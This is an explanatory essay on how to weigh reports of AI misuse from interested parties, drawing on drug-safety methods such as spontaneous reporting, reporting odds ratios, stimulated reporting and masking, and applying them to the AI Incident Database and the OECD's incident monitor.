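# Evidence standards for AI misuse reports from interested parties

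## Who reports AI misuse, and why drug safety is a useful comparison

AI misuse is the intentional use of an AI system to cause or assist harm. Fraudsters copy the voice of a victim's relative to ask for money, phishing gangs have a chatbot write their fake websites, and political operatives circulate AI-generated video of events that never happened. Nobody counts these acts directly. The public learns of them from reports, mostly from parties with a stake in how readers interpret them, such as the company whose model was misused, a firm that sells protection, a newspaper, or a plaintiff.

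Drug regulators have worked with evidence of this kind since the 1960s. They receive incomplete and duplicate reports of suspected side effects, often from people with motives of their own, and have developed methods for learning from these reports. Their field, pharmacovigilance, is the monitoring of medicines already on sale for harms that earlier trials missed.

### One event, three reports

A report is a document that makes a claim, and an incident is the event it describes. Suppose a father gets a call from what sounds like his daughter, begging for bail money. He goes to his bank to send the money, but a clerk talks him out of it. The bank puts out a press release about its alert staff. A company that sells software for detecting synthetic voices cites the call in a blog post about a surge in such fraud. If a newspaper then runs a story quoting both, there are three reports of one incident.

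The case is an incident even though the money never left the account. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives a very similar case as an example of "near harm", provided that the sources document both the chain of events and the clerk's intervention.

An interested party is someone reporting misuse who stands to gain or lose money, customers, legal position or influence from how the report is received. All three qualify here. The bank wants to reassure its customers and avoid discussing the transfers its clerks let through. The vendor gains buyers if readers believe that software produced the voice. The newspaper gets a story. None of them is necessarily lying, and the father certainly took a call. But the claim that software produced the voice, which makes this an AI incident, may rest only on the frightened father's impression and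 the vendor's word.

Calls like this are often reported. The new entries for May to July 2026 in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) include a $13,000 extortion that used the supposed voice of a Washington man's daughter, a fake kidnapping call to a mother in the San Francisco Bay Area, and a resident of Indore, India, who lost about $2,000 to an imitation of a relative. The entry titles often, and rightly, include "reportedly" and "purported".

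### What each reporter can see, and what it gains

| Reporter | What it can see | What it gains by reporting | What it gains by silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Prompts, outputs and accounts on its own service; seldom what happened to the victim | A name for vigilance, publicity for a powerful model, support for a policy it favours | No document for plaintiffs to use, no bad press, no hints for the next attacker |
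| Security vendor | Traces on its customers' machines; seldom the attacker's prompts | Sales and press coverage | Client confidentiality, secrecy about how it detects attacks |
| News media | What victims, officials, companies and court files tell its journalists | Readers | Lower costs, continued access to sources |
| Academics with vendor funding | Whatever data or model access the vendor grants | Publications, further grants | The funder's goodwill, if the result is unwelcome |
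| Litigants | Their own records, plus what a court makes the other side hand over | Damages, a settlement or a conviction | For a defendant, no admissions; for a plaintiff, sometimes a better settlement |
| Rival firms | Public information and their own tests of a competitor's product | Customers who switch, stricter rules for the competitor | No scrutiny of the same weakness in their own product |

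It is easy to infer a party's motives from its position, but having a motive does not make its report false. The table shows that the party best placed to observe an event often has the most at stake in it.

This is clearest with AI companies. In 2026, Google alleged that a group called Outsider Enterprise had used Google's Gemini model to create phishing sites (AIID Incident 1534). Google also held the usage records that would support the allegation. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) describes this gap in knowledge between AI developers and regulators as a basic obstacle to regulation. Its example is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who warned publicly in 2023 that advanced AI might create biosecurity risks. The warning may well have been right, but legislators could not check it because it relied on internal studies that Anthropic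 had not published.

Gailmard and colleagues also discuss "AI washing", in which companies overstate what their AI can do to investors, customers and regulators. A misuse report can have the same effect even if every sentence in it is true, because a model that helped a spy break into a ministry sounds very capable. They add that AI companies have reasons to resist regulation and, at other times, to lobby for it as protection against competitors. A frightening case study could help them lobby for it.

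Security vendors see a different part of the event. They find the attacker's tools on a customer's network and must usually guess how much of the work a language model did. Their reports can also cause harm, as one allegedly did in Incident 1587 on Atherton's list. The allegation is that an AI-assisted threat report by the security firm Koi Security led to the blocking of domains belonging to a company called MeetingTV.

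Litigants include prosecutors. In September 2026, prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam that allegedly used voice-cloning technology and took at least NT$900 million (about US$28 million) from more than 20,000 victims, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Prosecutors can seize computers and question suspects, which newspapers cannot do, but an indictment still presents only one side's case.

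As a rule of thumb, Atherton and McGregor tell their editors that an institution's own document can be authoritative on what the institution said or did, but also slanted to protect the institution from blame. Journalists are more independent but may depend on partial access or anonymous sources. The best records usually combine both kinds of source.

### The two large public databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a catalogue of real-world harms and near harms involving AI systems, run by a non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. It covers accidents, such as robotaxi crashes, as well as misuse, such as voice cloning. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, date its public launch to November 2020 and counted 547 incidents and 2,813 attached reports in September 2023. By spring 2026 it held 1,460 incidents, according to Mengesha, Owen and colleagues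 (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Incident numbers on the database's home page had reached 1828 by mid-November, but they run a little ahead of the true count because editors retire some numbers when they merge duplicates.

Anyone may submit a report, and human editors decide what to do with it. In practice, a small group submits most of them. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions received by then (84%). Most of these people pass on news articles they come across about incidents; a few run keyword alerts or search the foreign-language press. The material is mainly journalism, with some academic articles, court filings and social media posts.

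The AI Incident Database (AIID) records public allegations and, its editors Atherton and McGregor write, "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim". An entry requires that at least one source supports the essential event, that AI helped cause the harm, and that the editor can express any remaining doubt without speculating. These criteria check only for relevance and minimal support, so a policymaker who cites an entry as established fact is claiming more than the editors do.

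The second database belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich democracies. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is much larger and almost fully automated. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". Language models then classify the AI-related events as incidents (AI led to actual harm), hazards (AI could plausibly lead to harm) or unrelated (everything else). Another model writes each event's title and summary from three of its articles.

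Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* in spring 2026. By November the total had reached about 18,935. Very few of these entries are misuse in the strict sense. Those for 10 November 2026 include a solid case of misuse, in which a British fraudster was convicted after using ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million takeover bid. But they also include, as hazards, Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components and a German official's forecast of job losses over 15 years.

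The OECD does not verify the accuracy of the articles, and it calls the AIM a monitor of "media discourse". Its research paper on the data, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, accordingly tracks how press attention shifts between themes. The AIM is a good place for an editor to find leads, but it is a weak count of harms.

### How a suspected drug reaction reaches a regulator

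A woman starts taking a new tablet, and two weeks later her skin blisters. Her doctor suspects the tablet. In the United States, the doctor can report that suspicion to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of medicines. The FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* states that the reporter doesn't have to prove the drug caused the reaction. Specialists call an unsolicited report like this a spontaneous report, and it may come from a doctor, a patient, a lawyer or a company.

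The doctor or the patient may voluntarily report to the FDA directly. If they tell the manufacturer instead, it must by law pass on what it learns to the FDA. Manufacturers must submit the most urgent class of report within 15 days.

Reports from both routes go into one database. For years this was the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). When the FDA described it in a set of slides, it held about 24 million reports, dating back to 1969. On 11 March 2026 the agency launched a replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which combines several of its older databases (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems*). The switch did not change companies' duty to submit reports, according to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

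Next the FDA's analysts look for potential safety signals, which are patterns or clusters of reports that may point to an unknown risk. One woman's blisters could come from an infection or another medicine. If forty doctors who have never met report the same blisters in patients who took the same tablet, coincidence is a poor explanation and the agency has reason to investigate further. The FDA publishes lists of the signals it is investigating. It explained in a fact sheet archived in 2008 that a drug's appearance on such a list meant the agency had begun an analysis to find out whether there was a safety problem. Some of these inquiries end in a recall or a change in the rules for using the drug.

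So a report is only a reason to investigate. The FDA repeats this wherever it publishes the data. On its public dashboard, it warned of duplicate and incomplete reports and said that the figures alone do not show how safe a drug is. The number of reports also depends on publicity and on how long the drug has been on the market.

AI has the first half of this system. The AIID and the AIM collect reports, but no agency has both a duty to investigate suspicious clusters and the power to demand records. In 2024, Dixon and Frase recommended an independent body to investigate AI incidents. Without one, whoever edits or relies on the databases has to weigh the reports, as the FDA's analysts would for a drug.

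### Duty in one field, choice in the other

The largest difference between the fields is who decides what gets reported. American drug companies have had to report adverse reactions to the FDA since Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in 1962, according to Gailmard and colleagues. A manufacturer therefore regularly submits reports that count against its own product. It may delay them or word them favorably, but it cannot lawfully submit only the ones it likes.

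AI companies can mostly choose whether to report misuse of their models. A few laws limit this choice, but only for the most serious events. Otherwise, a company that finds criminals using its model can publish the case, mention it briefly or say nothing, and it decides when to publish and how much detail to give. The public therefore sees a selection of cases, chosen by companies that know which ones make their models look capable, which make their safeguards look effective and which would help in an argument about regulation.

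Fear of lawsuits, however, discourages companies from reporting. Sean McGregor, who founded the AIID, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (June 2026) that companies are best placed to catalogue incidents because they have the engineers and know the context. But such a catalogue also records harms, which plaintiffs must prove to win damages. Plaintiffs can demand internal documents, so a company's honest analysis of what went wrong may be used as evidence against it. McGregor points to the jury that found Meta and Google liable in March 2026 in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand similar suits waiting on the outcome.

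McGregor writes that many companies respond by collecting "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without being labelled "harm". McGregor advises companies to go further and have in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements in a way that adds no liability. This might well make products safer, but the public record would remain about as sparse as it is now.

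McGregor is an interested party too. The essay ends by asking for donations to the AIID, and it argues from incentives and long experience, without figures on how many incidents companies have not disclosed. Still, its advice to companies would not bring the AIID any new reports, which suggests the advice is sincere, and the legal mechanism it describes is real.

The incentives to publicize misuse and to keep quiet about it probably apply to different cases. When a foreign hacking group abuses a model, the company can appear as the defender who caught it, and few victims are likely to sue. McGregor makes a related point that governments find it much easier to collect data on security threats than data that could increase the liability of powerful firms. By contrast, the AIID's Incident 1487 is an allegation that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and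 anything OpenAI wrote about it could end up in front of a jury. The companies' own reports are therefore likely to overrepresent foreign hacking and underrepresent cases that could expose them to lawsuits, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

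## Reporting biases known from drug safety and their AI counterparts

A company's choice of which cases to publish is one of several reporting biases. Drug safety researchers have identified others and measured some of them by comparing the reports in a database with figures from another source. Most of these biases have a counterpart in AI misuse reporting. An editor should know which counterparts have supporting evidence and which rest on the argument that the same causes should have the same effects.

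### Under-reporting and the stages of loss

Most side effects never reach a regulator. Graeff, Wehler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions*, estimate that up to 95% go unreported, and Jordan, Logan and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles*, give about the same figure. Side effects go unreported because forms take time to fill in and doctors may not connect a symptom such as dizziness with a drug. In surveys that Graeff and colleagues cite, only 43% of general practitioners knew that their professional code required them to report, and 16.6% had reported a reaction within a year.

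Reported cases differ from unreported ones, so an analyst can't account for the missing cases just by multiplying by twenty. Graeff and colleagues compared 2,022 spontaneous reports that a German doctors' commission received in 2017 with 2,215 cases that trained staff had looked for in the emergency departments of four hospitals. Patients in the spontaneous reports had a median age of 61 and took a median of two medicines, compared with 73 years and seven medicines for the hospital patients. People aged 80 or over made up about a tenth of the reports but more than a quarter of the hospital cases. The most frequent suspects were cholesterol-lowering drugs, including a newly approved group, in the reports and blood thinners in the hospital cases.

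Some of this gap comes from the method, since emergency departments see older and sicker people and the reporting form makes listing other medicines optional. Even so, the two sources differ too much to convert one into the other by simple multiplication.

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route AI harms take into a public database as a funnel of six stages. A harm that fails at any stage never appears in the database. The right-hand column below applies the stages to an invented case in which a thief uses a chatbot to write a phishing email.

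| Stage | What must happen | How the phishing case could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and someone can detect it | The victim never notices the stolen password |
| Attribution | Someone recognises AI's part in the harm | The victim assumes that a person wrote the email |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | The bank refunds the money and deletes the email |
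| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches someone who reports it | The file stays in the bank's fraud department |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | A local paper covers the case, but no contributor reads it |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definitions | The article gives the editor too little evidence that AI was involved |

Losses compound across the six stages. If half the cases of one kind survived each stage, one in 64 would reach the database. If 80% of another kind survived each stage, about one in four would. The second kind would then look about 17 times as common as the first, even if the two were equally frequent.

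Mengesha and colleagues expect a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the United States to be reported easily. They expect reporting to be least likely for a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country, where no claimant has the money to sue and no journalist takes an interest. Terrorism cases fall in between because the authorities suppress some of them to protect national security.

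Under-reporting is well documented for at least one kind of AI harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in roughly 2.4 million conversations with American users in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The estimates extrapolate from OpenAI's figures to the whole industry and could be well off, but no plausible correction would close a gap of that size. These conversations are product failures rather than misuse. Misuse is almost certainly under-reported too, since criminals have every reason to hide it, but the extent is much harder to establish.

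### Do reports peak after a launch?

In 1984 J. C. P. Weber observed that reports about anti-inflammatory drugs climbed until about the end of a drug's second year on the market and then declined. The usual explanation is that doctors watch a new drug closely and stop reporting its side effects once they are familiar. If this pattern, known as the Weber effect, is general, comparing reports for a two-year-old drug with those for a ten-year-old one makes the newer drug look worse than it is.

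Later studies have mostly failed to find a general rule. *The Weber Effect and the United States Food and Drug Administration* (Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014) examined 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010. AdverseEvents (2014), the healthcare informatics company that published the analysis, announced that it had debunked the effect. A company in that business presumably gains if customers trust the FDA's data, so it is worth checking the result against a second source. *Diverging Safety Signals* analyzed European Union reports on three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. Reports on nusinersen peaked at the end of the second year, as Weber would have predicted, but reports on the other two drugs did not follow the pattern.

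Evidence from Japan suggests that active collection and increased prescribing can each produce a peak in reports of side effects. For the first six months after a drug's launch there, company representatives regularly visit hospitals to collect these reports. *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan* (Matsuda, Aoki and colleagues, 2015) examined five drugs and found that reports on three of them peaked within those six months. Doctors also reported reactions to all five drugs more promptly during that period than afterwards. Reports on a fourth drug surged later, after regulators lifted a rule that limited each prescription to two weeks' supply and prescribing greatly increased.

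All the study's authors worked for the manufacturer, Chugai, and the study had no comparison drug without the visits and no count of patients. Still, it suggests that the timing of a peak depends more on who is collecting reports and how many people take the drug than on any natural life cycle.

A new AI model attracts journalists and testers much as a new drug attracts doctors' attention, and Mengesha and colleagues list novelty among the features that make an incident more likely to enter a database. A burst of reports after each release is therefore plausible, but the drug studies give no reason to expect reports to follow a standard curve. If reports about a voice-cloning tool fall away a year after its release, fraudsters may have abandoned it, or journalists may have lost interest. An editor can't assume either explanation. Adjusting the figures for a Weber effect would also be a mistake,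 because many drugs do not show one.

### Publicity and the New Zealand antidepressant

Stimulated reporting is a rise in reports that follows publicity, warnings or lawsuits rather than a rise in events. When the harm is already notorious, specialists also call it notoriety bias. One of the clearest measured cases comes from New Zealand, where the government's pharmaceutical agency, Pharmac, moved 45,000 patients taking the antidepressant venlafaxine to a new generic version in 2017. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) tracked the side-effect reports that reached the national monitoring centre before, during and after two rounds of negative news coverage.

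The switch to the new tablets took place in 2017. In the five months before any media coverage, the centre received an average of 6 reports a month. Two large news outlets then ran three critical stories, in February and April 2018, and the average rose to 25.5 before falling back to near its old level by the summer. From September to November, the country's most-watched television news programme broadcast four items, in which patients described how ill they felt. The centre received an average of 79.25 reports a month from September to December. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the programme had mentioned, rose from 0.4 a month to 24.

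Viewers of the second broadcast heard that more than 200 people had already reported reactions. By then, the news coverage included the number of reports, and this coverage was prompting more people to report.

These figures need some caution because the monthly totals varied widely and the overall rise was only just significant at the conventional threshold (p = .046). Reports of dizziness, which the programme had not mentioned, also rose, from 0.2 to 7 a month, so the coverage may have made patients more watchful in general.

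Some patients probably felt ill already and learned from television that they could report it. Others may have blamed the new tablet for headaches they would have had anyway. MacKrill and colleagues think expectation also played a part, because people who have heard that a tablet causes nausea watch for it, grow anxious and may really feel sick. This is the nocebo effect, the harmful counterpart of the placebo effect. Researchers cannot separate these explanations by counting reports. But if the nocebo account is even partly right, publicity both brought existing symptoms to light and caused real ones in people who would otherwise have been well.

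Publicity about AI misuse could also plausibly lead to misuse, but through its effect on perpetrators rather than victims. The venlafaxine study is not evidence for this, though MacKrill and colleagues compare their result with research on imitation after media coverage of suicides and mass shootings, which is closer to the AI case. Potential fraudsters can learn from an article about a voice-cloning fraud that the method works, and they can use a company's account of how someone abused its model as instructions. But professional criminals have better sources than newspapers, and the same article can help parents and bank clerks recognise the fraud. Publicity could therefore increase or reduce misuse overall.

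An editor can roughly check how publicity affected reporting by recording when each event happened as well as when someone reported it. If a wave of reports after a famous case describes calls that families received months earlier, the publicity has prompted people to report old events. If the calls came after the coverage, callers may be imitating the case, or people may have become quicker to suspect AI in strange calls.

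Official warnings seem to affect reporting less than television does, at least on average. Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulated reporting*, studied FDA alerts for 100 drugs, with sham alerts as a control. Reports rose by at least 1% after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham ones. Most of these authors, too, worked for AdverseEvents. Counting the alerts that preceded a small rise also gives little information about occasional large rises, and in a supplement Hoffman and colleagues list drugs for which reports of the reaction named in the alert increased sharply. Jordan and colleagues cite a French example, in which reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, more than doubled after the problem gained attention in 2001.

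Publicity also changes who reports. Graeff and colleagues found that after the media discussed psychiatric side effects of hormonal contraceptives, the share of reports that came from patients rose from 23.5% to 98.6%. The typical patient listed six reactions, while the typical health professional listed one. The contents of a database can thus change substantially within months even if its reporting forms stay the same.

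Both AI databases depend on the news, so a harm that gets no coverage will seldom have an entry in either. The loop from New Zealand can also occur here. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the AIM's filters let through articles that explain a pattern instead of describing an event, so a feature on the rise of AI fraud may enter the database as another incident. The dependence on publicity is documented, but it is hard to say how much of any particular rise in recorded incidents it explains.

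### The reporting odds ratio

Analysts commonly calculate a reporting odds ratio (ROR) to tell whether a drug has an unusual number of reports of some event. The calculation starts from a table that sorts every report in the database into one of four cells.

| | Reports of the event | Reports of other events |
|---|---|---|
| The drug in question | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

The formula is ROR = (a/b) / (c/d). It divides the odds that a report on this drug concerns the event by the same odds for all other drugs. A result of 1 means the event makes up the same share of reports for this drug as for the rest.

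Suppose the database holds 200 reports on the tablet taken by the woman with blistered skin, 20 that mention blisters and 180 that mention only other complaints. Among reports on all other drugs, 1,000 mention blisters and 99,000 do not. The ROR is (20/180) / (1,000/99,000), or 11. That is well worth investigating, but it does not mean that the tablet makes blisters eleven times as likely, because the calculation uses only reports and leaves out the number of people who took the tablet and stayed well.

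The ROR is also easy to distort. Suppose a law firm advertises for patients with blisters and files 80 more reports on the tablet. This raises a to 100 and the ROR from 11 to 55, even though the tablet is no more dangerous than before.

### An HIV drug and the lawyers

Something very similar seems to have happened with tenofovir disoproxil, a widely used HIV drug. In the United States, many people sued over damage to their bones and kidneys, in what is called a mass tort. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) searched 20.7 million FDA reports from 2004 to mid-2026, after removing duplicates, for osteonecrosis, the death of bone that has lost its blood supply. It excluded cases that appeared to involve the jaw, which have different causes. Of the remaining 24,087 cases, 7,027 listed tenofovir disoproxil as the suspect drug.

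The drug's reporting odds ratio (ROR) for bone death was 157.9 across all reports, but 6.33 when Qi and colleagues kept only those by health professionals. Of the 7,027 cases, 5,937 (84.5%) carried the FDA's code for a lawyer, 148 came from health professionals, and the other 942 came from consumers or had no occupation on the form. Lawyers submitted 2.6% of all reports in the database, but 25.8% of those about bone death.

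The lawyers' clients may have known something that the professionals missed. To test this, Qi and colleagues repeated the analysis in Canadian and Japanese databases, where lawyers file almost no reports of this kind.

| Reports | Cases of bone death with the drug | ROR (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, all reporters | 7,027 | 157.9 (153.4–162.6) |
| United States, health professionals | 148 | 6.33 (5.38–7.45) |
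| Canada | 3 | 6.24 (2.00–19.4) |
| Japan | 18 | 10.5 (6.60–16.8) |

The Canadian estimate rests on only three cases, and the Japanese estimate is somewhat higher than that of the American professionals, but neither country's estimate is close to 157.9. The interval around that figure is narrow only because there were so many reports, and a large number of reports from one campaign produces an estimate that is very precise but wrong.

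An ROR of about 6 would still count as a signal, so the lawyers did not necessarily invent the problem. Part of that signal comes from HIV itself, which raises the risk of bone death. Among Japanese patients with HIV, the drug's ROR was 2.75 (interval 1.26 to 6.00), so Qi and colleagues do not rule out a modest real link. For an editor, a reporter's motive is a reason to recalculate the signal rather than discard the claim, because who reports a problem can inflate a real signal about 25-fold.

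Deleting every report with a lawyer's code does not remove the problem either. When Qi and colleagues tried this across all 47 drugs that had raised a signal, 46 of the signals remained. People recruited by law firms often report as consumers or leave the occupation blank, so the code catches only some of them. Past litigation also does not prove that a signal is inflated. Testosterone products have drawn mass lawsuits too, yet lawyers filed only 2.4% of the bone-death cases for testosterone, and the signal held up in reports from professionals. Two FDA officials have written that reports associated with litigation can affect signal detection (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals*).

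Lawsuits generate entries in the AI databases. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIM for cases of chatbots and self-harm, lawsuits accounted for a good part of the individual cases they found. Litigation plausibly also makes one company look worse than its rivals, though this finding doesn't show that. A firm with many American users and a lot of money will attract more suits, and each suit makes headlines when the plaintiff files, when the judge rules and when the parties settle.

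The lawyers' forms on tenofovir added little that a doctor's report would not have contained. But an AI lawsuit can uncover a company's chat logs, so some of the best evidence on misuse may come from such cases, even though they are the most partisan source.

### Spillover to similar products

Bad publicity about one product can increase reports about similar products. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* (Kei and Uesawa, 2025) defines this spillover effect as an increase in reports on drugs of the same type and use as the one under scrutiny. For example, a patient who has heard that one cholesterol drug damages muscles may blame her own, different cholesterol drug for an aching leg.

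The tenofovir data come close to a measured example of spillover. Emtricitabine and efavirenz are two other HIV drugs that manufacturers combine with tenofovir disoproxil in a single pill. Emtricitabine had an ROR for bone death of 45.8 in all reports and 4.79 in those from professionals. For efavirenz, the figures were 38.9 and 2.22. Lawyers had filed about 80% of the cases for each. The data show how an accusation against one ingredient can lead to reports against the others in the same pill, although this is not pure spillover because many of these patients had taken tenofovir in the same tablet.

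AI products are easier to confuse than drugs. A victim may call any chatbot "ChatGPT", and a reporter who has just covered one voice-cloning company may name it in the next story about a cloned voice without knowing which software the caller used. An editor can guard against such mix-ups by asking what evidence links the named product to the event.

A related effect can occur when analysts use one company's published data to represent a whole industry, while the records of competitors that publish nothing stay hidden. OpenAI has published the share of its users whose conversations show signs of suicidal planning, but Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026. Mengesha and colleagues therefore applied OpenAI's rate to every chatbot, and they acknowledge that this becomes riskier as OpenAI's share of users shrinks.

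### Masking

A flood of reports about one product can also hide a problem with another. The tablet in the earlier example had an ROR of 11. If lawyers filed 9,000 reports of blisters against a different drug, cell c would grow from 1,000 to 10,000, and the tablet's ROR would drop to (20/180) / (10,000/99,000), or 1.1. The signal would disappear even though the reports about the tablet hadn't changed.

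Qi and colleagues measured this masking with 34 drugs that have no plausible way of killing bone, such as antihistamines and statins. Their RORs should have been close to 1, but all 34 were lower, with a median of 0.16, because a few heavily reported groups of drugs had raised the background so much. Bone-strengthening drugs and the HIV drugs in the lawsuits accounted for 58% of all cases. Removing those reports raised the median for the 34 drugs to 0.38 and roughly doubled the RORs of the drugs that had already raised credible signals.

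In addition, 43 drug names that had shown no signal now met the criteria for one. Qi and colleagues treat these as leads, not discoveries, because most of the drugs are given to patients who are prone to bone death for other reasons. Still, the absence of a signal in a crowded database is poor evidence of safety.

Something similar has happened in an AI database. In the AIID search on chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate how many people or conversations each entry covered. The estimates totaled 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two composite narratives, which are entries that describe a pattern across cases rather than a single identifiable event. One concerned an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other concerned an assessment of harmful chatbot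 characters on several platforms.

Masking can distort percentages as well as counts, even without composite entries. If a scandal doubles the number of deepfake entries, malware's share of the database can fall even while malware attacks are increasing. A pie chart of incident types is therefore a poor basis for deciding where to spend money. Masking may also occur earlier, when editors with limited time process well-known cases and leave obscure ones in the queue. This is plausible for a database that relies on a small group, but it is harder to detect from the outside.

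### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Unlike drugs, attackers try to escape notice. They "declare nothing", as Mengesha and colleagues put it, and their failed attempts go unreported. They can also read the reports about themselves and change their methods. This makes misuse harder to count. When Mengesha and colleagues tried their method for judging trends on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, both came out as unclassifiable.

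The victim may also not know that AI was involved. The woman with the blisters knows she took a tablet and can find its name on the box, but someone who typed a password into a fake bank website cannot tell whether a chatbot wrote the page, let alone which one. This complicates calculating an ROR for AI models, because each report has to be assigned to a row of the table according to the product involved. Reports that name no product would fit in neither row, and those that do name one would come disproportionately from companies describing their own models.

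The number of independent observers also differs. The forty doctors in the blister example reached their suspicions separately. If an AI company announces that it has banned forty accounts for writing malware, all forty observations come from one observer, and any error in its detection method may affect all of them. The remedy that worked for tenofovir is often unavailable too. Qi and colleagues still had 148 reports from professionals after excluding those from lawyers and consumers. In a typical case of model misuse, excluding the company's own report may leave nothing to analyse.

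Finally, AI products change while keeping the same name, whereas a drug stays the same from year to year, and regulators know if its manufacturer alters the formula. Mengesha and colleagues estimated from OpenAI's published figures that ChatGPT's default model gave an undesirable answer in about 60% of difficult conversations on suicide and self-harm until July 2025, about 20% in August and September, and about 8% for the rest of the year. Some users could also select older models. An entry that lists only "ChatGPT, 2025" could therefore refer to any of several products with very different safety records, so an editor who wants to compare it with anything else needs the date of the conversation and, if possible, the model version.

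## Deciding whether a report describes an incident

Correcting for these biases only makes sense if a report describes something that happened to somebody. Many submissions to an AI incident database instead contain a vendor's percentage, a university's demonstration of what an attack could look like, or an AI company's account of criminals it stopped before they reached anyone. An editor needs a quick first screen to sort submissions before spending hours checking whether a claim is true.

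### The four elements of a drug report

For drug regulators, a valid report on an individual case needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, at least one suspect drug and at least one adverse event. Regulators agree on these criteria internationally through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The latest text, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), took effect in the European Union in March 2026.

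The report about the woman with blistered skin passes if her doctor tells the regulator who she is, which tablet she took and what happened to her skin. A rumour that the tablet "gives people blisters" fails because it doesn't identify a patient, so nobody could tell whether two such rumours concerned the same person or find out whether that person recovered.

The checklist doesn't cover cause, which regulators consider later. Under the guideline, a spontaneous report counts as a suspected reaction even if it follows a lawsuit or news story, or if the reporter gives no opinion on the cause.

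A case that lacks any of the four elements does not qualify, but the company that received it should try to obtain the missing information. The 15-day deadline for urgent reports starts once the company has enough information to meet all four.

### The AIID's five questions

The October 2026 edition of Atherton and McGregor's guide for AIID editors has a five-question test, and four of the questions roughly match elements of the drug checklist.

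| AIID question | What the editor needs | Nearest drug element |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a specific event? | A distinct occurrence or a traceable series | Adverse event |
| Is an AI system identifiable? | A source establishing that AI was involved, even if nobody knows the model | Suspect drug |
| Did the system help cause the harm? | Reason to think the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it | None |
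| Is there harm or credible near harm? | An affected party and a consequence beyond ordinary inconvenience | Identifiable patient |
| Is the evidence adequate? | At least one source that supports the essential event | Identifiable reporter |

The AIID's editors have good reason to ask about cause so early. Unlike whether a patient took a tablet, whether AI was used is often in doubt, so without the third question they would have to accept any fraud that somebody blamed on AI. The drawback is that an editor may have to judge cause from a single news article.

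The two systems also treat an unnamed product in opposite ways. If a medical article gives only a drug's active substance, a manufacturer that cannot rule out its own product should presume that the product was its own and note in its report that the brand is unknown. Otherwise, the case could be lost because every manufacturer assumes the product was another company's. AIID editors must not guess a developer from its market share or from the style of an output, because a wrong guess would publicly link a company to a harm it had nothing to do with.

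### How common submissions fare

| Submission | Where it usually runs into trouble | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor's percentage of attacks that "use AI" | Specific event | Issue, or outside the database's scope |
| A laboratory demonstration | Harm or near harm | Issue |
| A blocked attempt | Near harm, which needs a real target and an outside intervention | Incident if it has both; otherwise issue or outside scope |
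| A named victim's loss | Evidence that AI was involved | Incident if a source establishes this |

Laboratory demonstrations can look like real attacks. In 2025 the security firm ESET found ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, that relied on a language model. An ESET researcher believed that criminals were already using it. The program, known as PromptLock, was a prototype from New York University (Slashdot, *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*). ESET responded that its samples were still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That may be true of the software, but the prototype had no victim, so it belongs in a database as a hazard rather than an incident. An editor who required reports to identify an affected party would have avoided mistaking it for an attack, even without technical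 knowledge.

Blocked attempts are harder to classify. Under the guide, a near harm counts only if something independent of the AI system stopped it, such as the bank clerk who talked the father out of his transfer. A built-in safeguard that works as designed usually doesn't count. There is no incident if a chatbot refuses a criminal's request for malware, but there probably is one if the chatbot complies and a hospital's technicians stop the resulting attack on their network.

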